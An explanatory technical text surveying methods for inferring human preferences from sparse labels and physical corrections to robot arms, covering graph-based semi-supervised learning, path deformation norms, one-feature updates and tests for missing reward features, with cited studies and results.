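The method works on a line, where evenly spread states give the straight segments of the mug example. In two or more dimensions, it fails when labels are scarce. In *Poisson Learning*, Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) scattered 10,000 points over a square and labelled one 0 and another 1. Nearly all the other points received a value very close to 0.5, with a narrow spike at each label.

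Suppose a person has labelled ten states, nine of them 0 and one −1. If all ten have the same number of connections, almost every other state gets a value near −0.1. A state next to the corrected one gets nearly the same value as a state far away, so the correction hardly spreads.

A random walk explains why. The value of an unlabelled state is the average of the first label reached by a walker that starts there and moves at random along the edges. When labels are rare, the walker wanders for so long that its starting point no longer affects which label it reaches first. Every unlabelled state then gets the same average of the labels, weighted by the number of connections each labelled state has.

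Recording more states without adding labels makes this worse. *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe, 2020) works out how many labels are enough. Let β be the fraction of states with labels and ε the distance within which the graph joins two states. A random walker needs about 1/β steps to find a label and travels about ε/√β in that time. This distance is short and labels spread properly if β is much larger than ε², but spikes form if β is much smaller. With ε = 0.05 and 100,000 recorded states, the threshold is around 250 labels, ignoring constant factors, which is more corrections than most people will give a robot.

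### Raising the exponent

Spikes form because they incur little penalty. A spike of height 1 and width r has a slope of about 1/r and fills a volume proportional to r^d, where d is the number of dimensions. If the penalty raises slopes to the power p, the spike's total penalty is about r^d × (1/r)^p = r^(d−p). With p = 2 in three dimensions, the penalty is proportional to r, so an extremely narrow spike incurs almost none. If p is greater than d, narrowing the spike increases the penalty.

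*Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) therefore studied the penalty Σ wᵢⱼᵖ |fᵢ − fⱼ|ᵖ. The paper showed that this penalty fails for every p ≤ d when the number of labels stays fixed and the number of unlabelled states grows without limit. It recommended p = d + 1, the smallest whole number that avoids the problem, because larger values make less use of the unlabelled states.

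*Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Slepčev and Thorpe, 2017) proves that p must exceed d but finds that this is not enough. On a graph with n nodes, a spike at a single node adds about 1/(nεᵖ) to the smoothness penalty, where ε is the largest distance at which the graph joins two states. Spikes therefore return unless ε is much smaller than n^(−1/p), which is 0.1 for 10,000 states and p = 4. The paper also proposes a version without this limit, which copies each label to the neighbouring states before filling in the rest.

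In practice the best exponent p can be far below the theoretical minimum. *A Near-Linear-Time Solver for Graph p-Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning* (Livne, 2026) tested several exponents on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The images vary in roughly 13 independent ways, so the theory requires p above 13. With one label for each of the ten digits, accuracy was 36% for p = 2, 64% for p = 3 and 61% for p = 15. With five labels per digit, p = 2 and p = 3 tied at 84%. Livne's explanation is that the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled images, and with only 10,000 the p = 2 solution has not fully collapsed. Raising p further then mostly smooths away real differences.

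Setting p to infinity, which is called Lipschitz learning, penalises only the steepest slope. It never produces spikes, but on some graphs it ignores where the unlabelled states are. Suppose two labels lie 4 units apart on a line, and recorded states are a third as dense in one stretch of length 1 between them as in the rest. According to El Alaoui and colleagues' equation, the slope is proportional to μ^(−2/(p−1)), where μ is the density of states. With p = 2, 75% of the change in value happens in the sparse stretch. With p = 3 it is 50%, and with p = ∞ only 25%, as if the states were evenly spread. A sparse stretch often separates two kinds of situation, such as cups above a table and cups above the floor, so it is a sensible place for a value to change.

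How much information about density is lost at p = ∞ depends on how the designer builds the graph. *Consistency of Lipschitz Learning with Infinite Unlabeled Data and Finite Labeled Data* (Calder, 2017) proves that the result ignores density when the graph joins all states within a fixed distance. Giving more weight to edges in dense regions makes the result depend on density again. *Algorithms for ℓp-based Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (Flores Rios, Calder and Lerman, 2019) finds that some information about density remains even at p = ∞ when the graph joins each state to its k nearest neighbours, which is more common in practice.

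### Higher-order penalties, reweighting and Poisson learning

Another remedy is to penalise bending, as the cubic spline does. On a graph, this means raising the matrix behind the Laplace penalty to a power s, where s = 1 penalises slopes and s = 2 penalises bends. Weihs and Thorpe (2023) showed in *Consistency of Fractional Graph-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning with Finite Labels* that s must be greater than d/2 for the method to work, so the slope penalty works only in one dimension and the bending penalty in up to three. As with large p, the method still fails if the graph has too many long connections.

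The kernels above do not have the same problem because they meet this condition. The norm of a Matérn kernel in d dimensions corresponds to a penalty of order ν + d/2, which is always greater than d/2. A very short length scale can still produce a spike, but the designer chooses that length scale and can see it.

A designer can also keep the ordinary squared penalty and strengthen the edges near labels, so that spikes there are penalised more. An early version strengthened only the edges that touch a labelled state. In *Properly-Weighted Graph Laplacian for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Calder and Slepčev (2018) proved that this version still collapses as unlabelled states accumulate, because the strengthened region shrinks to nothing. They instead multiply the weights by a factor that grows like 1/(distance to the nearest label)^α. Near a label, the solution then changes like distance^(α+2−d),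 so they require α > d − 2, which is exactly the condition for the solution to be continuous there.

Poisson learning, from Calder, Cook and colleagues, treats each label as a source that feeds its value, minus the average label, into the graph, whereas Laplace learning forces the function to equal each label. In the random-walk version, walkers start at the labelled states, carry the labels with them and count only until their positions no longer depend on where they started. *Convergence rates for Poisson learning to a Poisson equation with measure data* (Bungert, Calder and colleagues, 2024) proves that the method has a meaningful limit when the number of labels stays fixed and the number of unlabelled states grows.

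Calder and colleagues compared these methods on three image datasets with ten classes each. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over 100 random choices of one labelled image per class.

| Method | MNIST (digits) | FashionMNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace learning | 16.1 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Copying the nearest label | 55.8 | 44.5 | 31.4 |
| Strengthening edges at labels | 55.8 | 44.6 | 16.6 |
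| Exponent p above 2 | 72.3 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Poisson learning | 90.2 | 60.8 | 40.7 |

On the photographs, Laplace learning did about as well as guessing, which would give 10%. With five labels per class on MNIST, Laplace learning reached 69.5% and Poisson learning 95.3%. Poisson learning's advantage disappears when labels are plentiful. In a different test on images of digits, *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning on Hypergraphs* (2025) reports 12% for Laplace learning and 79% for Poisson learning when 2% of the images had labels. When 80% had labels, Laplace learning was slightly ahead, with 90% against 88%.

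Calder and colleagues also found that the spikes contain more information than they seem to. Laplace learning computes a score for each digit and picks the highest. With few labels, every image gets nearly the same scores, so the digit whose labelled image has the most connections is picked for almost every image. When they subtracted from each digit's score the value that nearly all images share, accuracy on MNIST rose from 16% to 85.9%.

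This fix would help a robot less, because a constant added to every state's reward already cancels out when the robot compares two equally long routes under a single reward function. The robot's problem is that the remaining differences in reward are tiny, so a second of extra travel time can outweigh the correction.

In Poisson learning, a correction has no effect if the person has given only one label, because the average equals that label and the source is zero. The method learns nothing until the person labels at least one other state differently. Its output is also on a different scale from the labels, which doesn't matter for picking a digit but does matter for weighing a correction against travel time.

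### Values with sharp boundaries

Smoothness is a poor assumption for some values. Whether a household robot may borrow a neighbour's drill depends on whether the neighbour has agreed, although the robot's movements are the same either way. A car may drive at 50 kilometres per hour where that is the limit, but not at 51. Consent and legality often change abruptly, and a smooth prior spreads approval from permitted actions to similar ones that are forbidden.

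Labels on both sides of the line between permitted and forbidden states do not necessarily help. Suppose a person scores a permitted state +1 and a forbidden state −1, and the learner's features place them only 0.1 apart. With a squared-exponential kernel, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the learner predicts +0.02 and −0.02. This kernel heavily penalises such a sudden change, so the learner treats most of the difference between the labels as noise. The person would have to repeat each label about 50 times to move the predictions to +0.5 and −0.5.

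| Learner | Permitted state | Forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential kernel | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Matérn kernel, ν = 1/2 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| Squared-exponential kernel with a consent feature | +0.78 | −0.78 |

A rougher kernel helps somewhat, but the roughness then applies everywhere, including where the person's values are smooth. A better representation helps more. The last row adds a feature that equals 1 if the owner has agreed and 0 if not, with a length scale of 0.5. The two states are now far apart, so a function that changes smoothly with the new feature can take very different values in two otherwise identical situations. The correction also carries over to other objects whose owners have refused, provided the robot can find out whether they have.

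A designer who knows where the boundary lies can build it into the kernel instead. The kernels above are stationary, meaning they depend only on the difference between two states. A non-stationary kernel can also depend on where the states are. The designer can shorten its length scale near the boundary, or multiply its value by a small number when two states lie on opposite sides.

Unlabelled data can sometimes locate the boundary. El Alaoui and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional case where the true function jumps from −1 to 1 across a narrow gap in which few states occur. The penalty with p = 2 amounts to a non-stationary kernel that stretches distances where states are rare. Their bound on the error for p = 2 did not depend on how steep the jump was, while their bound for p = ∞ grew with it. Simulations showed the same pattern.

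This works only if the boundary falls in a gap in the data. Cars often travel at both 49 and 51 kilometres per hour, so a learner could not find a limit of 50 from a record of their speeds. The designer has to supply that boundary, or the person has to label enough examples on both sides of it.

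## Extending a push on a robot arm to the rest of its path

A person who pushes a robot arm touches it only briefly, at one point on its path. To learn about the person's values from that push, the robot has to guess how the rest of the path should change. Losey and colleagues have the robot make this guess with a formula simple enough to use while the arm is still moving.

### From a push to new weights

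The robot's planned path ξ_r is a list of waypoints, the positions it will pass through at successive moments. Φ(ξ_r) gives the total of each feature over all the waypoints. The path's reward is θ · Φ(ξ_r), where θ lists the feature weights, and the robot plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights. The robot follows this path using impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to the plan.

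After a push, the robot does four things:

1. It writes the push as a list U_h with one entry per waypoint. The entry for the current moment is the force of the push, and all the others are 0.
2. It computes the path that the person presumably wanted, ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h. The number μ sets the size of the deformation and the matrix A sets its shape.
3. It adds up the features along both paths and takes the difference, Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r).
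4. It changes the weights by θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) and plans a new path.

If the deformed path keeps the cup further from a laptop, the weight on laptop distance rises. Losey and colleagues call this the all-at-once update, because one push changes the weight of every feature that differs between the two paths. They also tested an update that changes only one feature's weight.

The update comes from a model of the person. Losey and colleagues assume that people are exponentially more likely to choose a path with a higher reward, minus a cost for moving it far from the robot's plan. They also assume that the weights start with a normal distribution around an initial guess θ₀, with variance α. After approximating an integral over all possible paths, they find that the most probable weights maximise

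Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2α)

where the sum runs over the pushes so far. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update in step 4. The learning rate α is therefore also a prior assumption about how far the person's weights may lie from the initial guess.

The steps do not shrink with repetition, so ten pushes that produce the same feature difference move the weights ten times as far as one. In practice, however, the robot replans after each update, and the person stops pushing once the path looks right.

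### What the choice of A assumes

Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, derive the deformation from a simple principle. The corrected path must pass through the position the person chose and keep its start and end. Among all such paths, the robot picks the one closest to its original plan, measuring the squared distance as

(ξ_h − ξ_r)ᵀ A (ξ_h − ξ_r)

A rule like this for measuring size or distance is called a norm. The solution changes the path by a multiple of the column of A⁻¹ for the pushed waypoint. This is the kernel prediction from a single noise-free label, with A⁻¹ as the kernel and moments in time as the states. The robot therefore uses one prior to extend the push to the rest of the path and another, made of its features and initial weights, to interpret the resulting path.

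The idea of choosing the norm comes from work on reusing demonstrations. In *Movement Primitives via Optimization*, Dragan, Muelling and colleagues (2015) consider a robot that has seen a movement once and must repeat it with a different start and goal. They look for the path with the new endpoints that is closest to the demonstration. Dynamic movement primitives, a common method for adapting demonstrations, solve this problem for one particular norm. Dragan and colleagues allow any norm, so the robot can pick one that suits the task or learn from the user how to adapt the movement. In their experiments, this made the adapted movements significantly more accurate.

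A can also link the joints of the arm. Marinho, Byravan and colleagues (*Functional Gradient Motion Planning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, 2016) plan paths with a kernel that has an entry for every pair of joints at every pair of times, so a change to the elbow at one time also moves the wrist shortly afterward. They aimed to avoid obstacles rather than to learn from people, but the same kernel could spread a person's push to other joints and times.

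### A laptop and a vase

Suppose a path has five movable waypoints between fixed ends. A laptop is beside waypoint 3 and a vase is beside waypoint 5, both on the same side of the path. A person who cares only about the laptop pushes waypoint 3 sideways by 1 unit, away from the objects.

The Euclidean norm, where A is the identity matrix, treats the waypoints as unrelated. The velocity norm sums the squared differences between neighbouring waypoints' displacements, and its matrix has 2 on the diagonal and −1 next to it. The acceleration norm sums the squared second differences, here with zero curvature at the ends. The velocity and acceleration norms correspond to the slope and bending penalties in the mug example.

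| Norm | Waypoint 1 | Waypoint 2 | Waypoint 3 (laptop) | Waypoint 4 | Waypoint 5 (vase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Velocity | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Acceleration | 0.47 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

Suppose each object has one feature, its distance from the waypoint beside it, which grows in proportion to the displacement. Depending on the norm, the push then raises the weight on the vase's feature by 0, 0.33 or 0.47 times as much as it raises the weight on the laptop's. With the velocity norm, the robot will now detour around any vase, on this path or another, even though the person has said nothing about vases.

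Repeating the push does not help, because both weights grow in the same proportion. If the vase stands on the other side of the path, the deformation moves the cup towards it, and the robot learns to prefer passing close to vases. The deformation also moves waypoints 1 and 2, which the arm has already passed, so a vase beside waypoint 1 would add as much to the learned weight on vases as one beside waypoint 5.

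The person can undo the mistake by pushing the arm back towards the vase at waypoint 5, but that push also spreads to the other waypoints. With the velocity norm, a push of 0.33 brings the vase's weight back to zero and lowers the laptop's from 1 to 0.8. With the acceleration norm, the same correction takes a push of 0.47 and lowers the laptop's weight to 0.30. This norm penalises bending so heavily that a push near the end of the path moves the middle further than the pushed waypoint.

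The norm also affects how much the robot learns from a push. In Losey and colleagues' formula, U_h is a force, and A and μ determine how far it moves the path. The same force moves waypoint 1 just over half as far as it would move waypoint 3 with the velocity norm, and about a third as far with the acceleration norm. Corrections near the start or the goal therefore teach the robot less, unless the designer adjusts for this.

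The Euclidean norm avoids all these errors, but it produces a path that jumps out at waypoint 3 and back at waypoint 4. Few people would want a robot to carry a cup of coffee that way. If the laptop is wide enough to reach from waypoint 2 to waypoint 4, the person probably meant to move all three waypoints.

Zhang and Dragan also suggest using a squared-exponential kernel for A⁻¹, which lets the designer directly set how far a push extends along the path. With a length scale of one waypoint, the vase gains 0.13 of the laptop's weight.

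### Which norm matches what people mean

Zhang and Dragan compared norms in simulated rooms, varying the number of object types and the number of objects of each type. They created 25 rooms for every combination and gave each room random true weights. A simulated user always corrected the waypoint furthest from the best path. They tuned the learning rate separately for each norm, so a wide deformation could not perform better just by making larger updates.

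Wide deformations worked better in rooms with few objects, and narrow ones in cluttered rooms. This is because, as in the vase example, a wide deformation changes the distance to more objects, and the robot learns something about each of them. The velocity norm did somewhat better than the Euclidean norm overall, except in rooms with both heavy clutter and many types of object.

They then asked 26 people to correct a seven-joint robot arm that had to keep a cup close to the table, over the table and away from a laptop. Each person used both the Euclidean and the velocity norm, making up to five corrections with each, in one of two scenes. One scene was chosen to suit wide deformations and the other to suit narrow ones.

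The velocity norm led to paths with a lower cost under the true weights, clearly in one scene but only marginally in the other. Participants also said that the paths deformed with the velocity norm were closer to what they had in mind and that the robot's response was easier to anticipate. This is fairly direct evidence that people intend a push to change more of the path than the single point where they apply it. The study compared the velocity norm only with the Euclidean norm, so it does not show that the velocity norm is the best choice. Zhang and Dragan acknowledge that a robot using their method must still commit to one norm, and they suggest learning it from the user.

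Some participants could choose where to correct the path, while others had to correct the point where it was most wrong. Those who could choose got better results but rated the corrected paths lower. The simulated user, which always corrected the largest error, may therefore be a poor model of how people teach.

### Learning a reward or only deforming the path

A robot could follow the deformed path without learning weights. This limits the damage from a poorly chosen A, because the unwanted detour around the vase disappears when the path ends. But the robot also retains nothing about avoiding the laptop. If it learns weights instead, it can avoid a laptop it has never seen, but it will also avoid vases until somebody corrects it.

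Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where a point-shaped robot carried coffee across a plane. The simulated person wanted the robot to avoid a laptop and guided it back whenever it strayed too far from the preferred path. Both versions used the same deformation formula, but one learned weights while the other only accumulated local changes. The version that learned weights needed fewer corrections, and after four it followed the preferred path on its own. Losey and colleagues conclude that learning also took less human effort, although one sentence in their paper says the opposite.

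In another simulation, Losey and colleagues tested how much their approximations worsened performance. They compared their update with a slower method that keeps a probability for each possible weight, and with impedance control, which learns nothing. They measured regret, the reward lost by not following the best path. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast update and 0.55 for the slower method. They call this difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and impedance control.

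The researchers' first user study had ten participants, all with technical backgrounds and none with experience of the robot. The seven-jointed arm started each task with the wrong objective. In one task it tilted a cup, in another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it passed over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the path they wanted and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control.

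With the learning robot, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path was closer to the desired one. All three differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). The survey results were just as clear, except on predictability:

| Survey scale (1 to 7, higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
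| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |

Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard enough push.

The study shows that learning from pushes is much better than ignoring them. It provides little evidence about A, because the norm would matter only if both robots learned, and the comparison robot learned nothing. Each task also had only one unknown weight, so the robot could not mistakenly learn about a second object, like the vase.

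### When one push only makes sense with the next

The update treats every push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong when two robot arms carry a bag of groceries together. The person wants to move the bag without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the right place but distorts the bag, and the second moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape.

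A robot that considers the first push in isolation will conclude that the person doesn't mind if the bag changes shape. Under the weight update above, the second push could at best cancel this lesson. The robot would then have learned nothing about whether the person cares about the bag's shape, even though the person took care to restore it.

Li and colleagues keep the deformation formula but apply each push to the path left by the previous one. For each candidate reward function, they add up the rewards of all the intermediate paths, giving less weight to earlier ones, and subtract a penalty for the effort of pushing. They then compare this total with the highest total possible with the same number of pushes under that reward function. A temporary distortion of the bag is now only weak evidence against a reward function that favors keeping its shape, because even a perfect teacher would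 have caused some distortion.

Finding the best sequence of pushes is slow because it requires choosing both when and how to push. Li and colleagues do this in advance for a set of candidate rewards, so the robot only has to look up the results while the person is pushing.

They tested the method with nine people and two real arms. The robots had to identify the person's assigned reward function from three candidates:

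| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Considering the whole sequence | 82% |
| Treating each push separately | 31% |
| Comparing only the first and last paths | 53% |

Guessing would give 33%, so treating the pushes separately was no better than chance. In an online simulation with 15 people, comparing only the first and last paths worked about as well as considering the whole sequence when there was one robot, but much worse when there were two. Considering the whole sequence helps most when the person cannot fix everything at once. However, the robots only had to choose among three candidates, which is easier than finding weights from scratch.

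### Replacing the fixed matrix

More recent methods often avoid choosing A in advance. One modest change is to limit how far a push can spread. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) deforms only a limited stretch of the path ahead of the robot. The deformation grows smoothly from zero, peaks in the middle of the stretch and fades to zero before the goal. If the stretch ends before the vase, the cup passes the vase at the same distance as before. The designer still has to choose the shape of the deformation, and the method changes the path rather than learning a reward.

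Another option is to let the person show the rest of the path. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people had given to a seven-jointed arm. Each correction included a new path from the point where the person stepped in, so they did not need a formula to generate one. They paired 30 points on the new path with 30 points on the robot's original plan, and trained a neural network to give the new point in each pair a higher value.

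They also used the robot's behaviour before the correction, assuming that the person valued it less at every step until they intervened. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık similarly argues that robots should learn both from when people intervene and from when they don't.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned values could identify where the person wanted the robot to put an object. They measured error as divergence from the correct answer, where 0 is perfect. The point-by-point comparisons gave an error of 0.07 with a neural network and 1.57 with a weighted sum of features. Comparing only the average values of the two paths gave 0.70, even with a neural network. The values learned from behaviour before the correction better predicted when a person would step in. Results were similar for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

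Using the person's own path removes the error that comes from a poorly chosen A, but the correction is still ambiguous. If the person happens to move the arm away from a vase while avoiding a laptop, the point-by-point comparisons still favour the positions further from the vase. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot, so their results do not show whether people would have to correct it less often.

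Some methods use the corrections as training data for the robot's behaviour instead of inferring a reward from them. In *PAKT* (2026), a person can pause the robot and guide it by hand, and the system adds everything recorded during the intervention to its training data. The reward comes from a classifier trained to recognise success. How far a correction spreads depends on the neural network and the rest of the data, so it is harder to predict than when it is set by a column of A⁻¹.

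*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) learns from people how the joints tend to move together during corrections. It keeps a few of these combined movements, and the robot learns by trial and error how much of each to use. This resembles learning the links between joints in Marinho's kernel, but the robot needs a separate measure of success to guide its trials. That measure may be whether the robot drops an object, but it won't reflect a preference for keeping coffee away from laptops unless somebody has already written that preference into the reward.

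*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) trains a neural network on advice such as "more to the left" and uses it to adjust the robot's actions in new situations. Each adjustment can take the robot further from the actions that people have commented on, where the network is less reliable. Schiavi and colleagues therefore collect more advice on the adjusted actions, and they cap the total adjustment when they expect the right action to be close to the original. Guiding a simulated four-legged robot to a goal took 350 to 500 pieces of advice, and collecting 500 from a person took 40 minutes. That is reasonable for training a robot to navigate, but a lot to ask of someone who only wants to protect a laptop.

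The scene edits that Ngui and colleagues tested need no deformation, because the robot repeats the same path while the person moves the objects. In the example, the person would slide the laptop away from waypoint 3. This would change the laptop's distance from the path but not the vase's, so the edit would provide no reason to avoid vases. The learner still has to decide how wide an area around the laptop to avoid, and two of the neural networks in the study made that area much too wide. Scene edits also cannot teach the robot about its own motion, such as how fast to move or how to hold the cup, so the person still has to push the arm to teach those things.

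## Deciding which feature a correction was about

A push on a robot arm usually changes several features at once. Someone who presses the arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup and pull it towards their body. Under the all-at-once update, the robot changes the weights of all three features. If the person cared only about height, they need more pushes to undo the other two changes.

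### Learning about one feature per push

Losey and colleagues also tested a one-at-a-time update, which assumes that the person wants each push to change a single feature, though that feature may differ from one push to the next.

To identify the feature, the robot considers each weight in turn. A small change in the weight of feature i would alter the robot's best path, and the feature totals along that path would change in some direction Jᵢ. Losey and colleagues assume that a person who wants to correct feature i changes the features roughly in that direction. If the push changed the feature totals by ΔΦ, they set

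P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

and choose the most probable i. Computing Jᵢ is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. This leaves a very simple rule. The robot finds the feature that changed most, updates its weight as before and leaves the other weights alone.

In the earlier laptop and vase example, a push away from the laptop also raised the vase's weight, by a third as much as the laptop's. The one-at-a-time update leaves the vase's weight unchanged. The push fits a correction about the laptop alone and a correction about both objects equally well, so the preference for the simpler explanation is a prior. This prior differs from the rule that chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads a correction over every feature that could explain it.

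Which feature "changed most" depends on how the designer scales each feature. Suppose a push lowers the cup by 5 centimetres and tilts it by 27 degrees. If the height scale covers 50 centimetres and the tilt scale 180 degrees, the changes are 0.10 and 0.15, so the robot learns about tilt. If the height scale covers only 25 centimetres, the height change becomes 0.20 and the robot learns about height instead. When features change by the same amount, as "laptop" and "object" would if a push moved the cup away from a lone laptop, the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

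Losey and colleagues first compared the two updates with a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to also pull it towards their body. On average, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps with the all-at-once update and 3.56 with the one-at-a-time update. When the simulated person made no mistakes, the two updates performed identically.

### The study with twelve people

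Twelve people then used both updates on a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup to a table. The reward's three features were the length of the path, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers explained how each update worked but did not tell participants to correct one feature at a time.

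| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Final error in tilt | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in height | All-at-once better (p < 0.001) | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
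| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants also felt that the one-at-a-time robot understood their corrections better (p = 0.031) and that they had to undo fewer of its mistakes (p < 0.01). They did not rate themselves as significantly more successful at teaching it.

The one-feature rule helped most when two features were wrong. The rule limits each push to one feature but doesn't limit the whole task to one, so a person can fix the tilt first and then the height. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is more useful when the teaching task is more complex.

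The worse result for height in the simpler task is harder to explain. Some pushes intended to lower the cup may have tilted it more than they lowered it. The robot would then have learned about tilt and nothing about height. Under the same rule, the robot learns from only one of the two changes when a person deliberately lowers and straightens the cup in one movement.

### When the right feature is not on the list

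Both updates assume that the robot already has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose a person wants the cup upright, but the robot's only adjustable feature is its distance from the table. Straightening the cup also moves it up or down a little, so the robot concludes that the person cares about height. The one-at-a-time update does not prevent this mistake, because it always chooses some feature from the list.

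*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to test whether any reward function on the robot's list explains a correction. Many models of human choice include a number β, which is high for a person who acts almost optimally and zero for one who acts at random. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each correction and call it "situational confidence". The estimate is low if no reward function on the list makes the correction look sensible.

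For a push, the robot compares the person's force u with the smallest force u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of force components and λ sets how much people dislike effort. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1, and the only known feature is height, which depends only on the downward force.

| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | Confidence β |
|---|---|---|---|
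| 1 down | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 1 down, 0.2 sideways | 1.04 | 1 | 25 |
| 1 down, 3 sideways | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

All three pushes change the height equally, and a system using an ordinary update would learn the same thing from each. But the third person spent most of their effort on something that did not affect the height, so height was probably not what they cared about.

The robot then converts this confidence into w, the probability that a known feature explains the correction, and multiplies the usual update by it:

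θ ← θ + αw ΔΦ

With w = 1, the robot learns as before, and with w = 0 it ignores the push. To calibrate w, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct specified features on a real arm, then calculated the confidence with and without each feature on the robot's list. Confidence was significantly higher when the feature was on the list (p = 0.0017). Pushes about missing features still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a robot that always used w = 1 would have learned from them.

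In a further study, 12 people corrected either the height or the tilt of a cup, and the robot sometimes lacked the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, scaling by confidence brought the robot's behaviour closer to the desired path (p = 0.001) and reduced unnecessary changes to the weights (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly on either measure. Participants noticed less unintended learning with scaling (p = 0.0046) but did not think the robot understood the task better. This is reasonable because scaling keeps the robot from learning the wrong preference but does not teach it the right one.

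### How the test can be fooled

A robot can attribute a correction to a feature it knows when the correction was about something else. In a related experiment with full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to keep a cup away from their body. The robot had features for the table and a laptop but none for the person. From one starting position, its confidence was appropriately low for every possible reward function. From another, some of the paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that people were avoiding the laptop.

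A longer feature list makes this more likely, because it gives the robot more ways to explain any single correction. Adding features therefore lowers the chance that the right one is missing but makes a missing one harder to detect. Varied corrections help. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12 demonstrations, including some in which people ignored the laptop, the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation fell.

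The test can also give a false alarm. The robot's table feature added up the height at every point along the path, so the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot's model rated a single such demonstration as noisy, even though the model included the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence may mean that either the features or the model of human behaviour is wrong.

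*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in comparisons between two answers. In its model, the strength of a preference is the true difference in value multiplied by how much attention the person gives it, plus a default tendency. With no default tendency, a difference of 5 with attention 0.1 produces the same 62% preference as a difference of 0.5 with attention 1. A system therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether people are overlooking an important difference or noticing a trivial one. Xing found that response times contained information about the size of the difference that single choices lacked. The confidence test similarly uses the force of a push as well as its effect on the features.

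### Teaching a missing feature

A robot with low confidence can ask the person to teach it the missing feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) does this with Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the FERL method mentioned in the first section. The person provides "feature traces", movements that start where the feature is strongest and end where it is weakest. To teach closeness to a laptop, they place the robot's hand above the laptop and guide it outwards until the distance seems comfortable, then repeat this in other directions.

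A trace does not require exact scores, which people find hard to give. The feature only has to keep falling along the way, so every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with 31 states, about the average in the experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns to predict which state in each pair has the higher value. Training also encourages the starting states to all have the same value, and the end states too. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and goes back to the original push to learn the feature's weight.

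Even with traces, much of what the network learns about a feature depends on prior assumptions. It has to infer the feature's value wherever no trace went, using only the inputs the designer provides. When given both positions and orientations, the network picked up accidental correlations, so Bobu and colleagues gave it only one or the other. Someone therefore had to know in advance whether a feature concerned the cup's position or its tilt. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to find discontinuous features cumbersome to teach. A neighbour's consent to lend a drill is discontinuous because it does not fade gradually along a path.

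Four traces from an expert teacher were enough to teach a feature for distance to a table or a laptop, but a feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more. Twelve people new to the method taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096).

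The researchers also tested whether the new features led to better rewards. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature that mattered. They compared FERL with a neural network that was given the known features and learned the reward from demonstrations. FERL's rewards were closer to the true ones with any number of traces from one to ten, although each demonstration contained about twice as many states as a trace. Traces also cover places that good demonstrations avoid, such as the space directly above a laptop.

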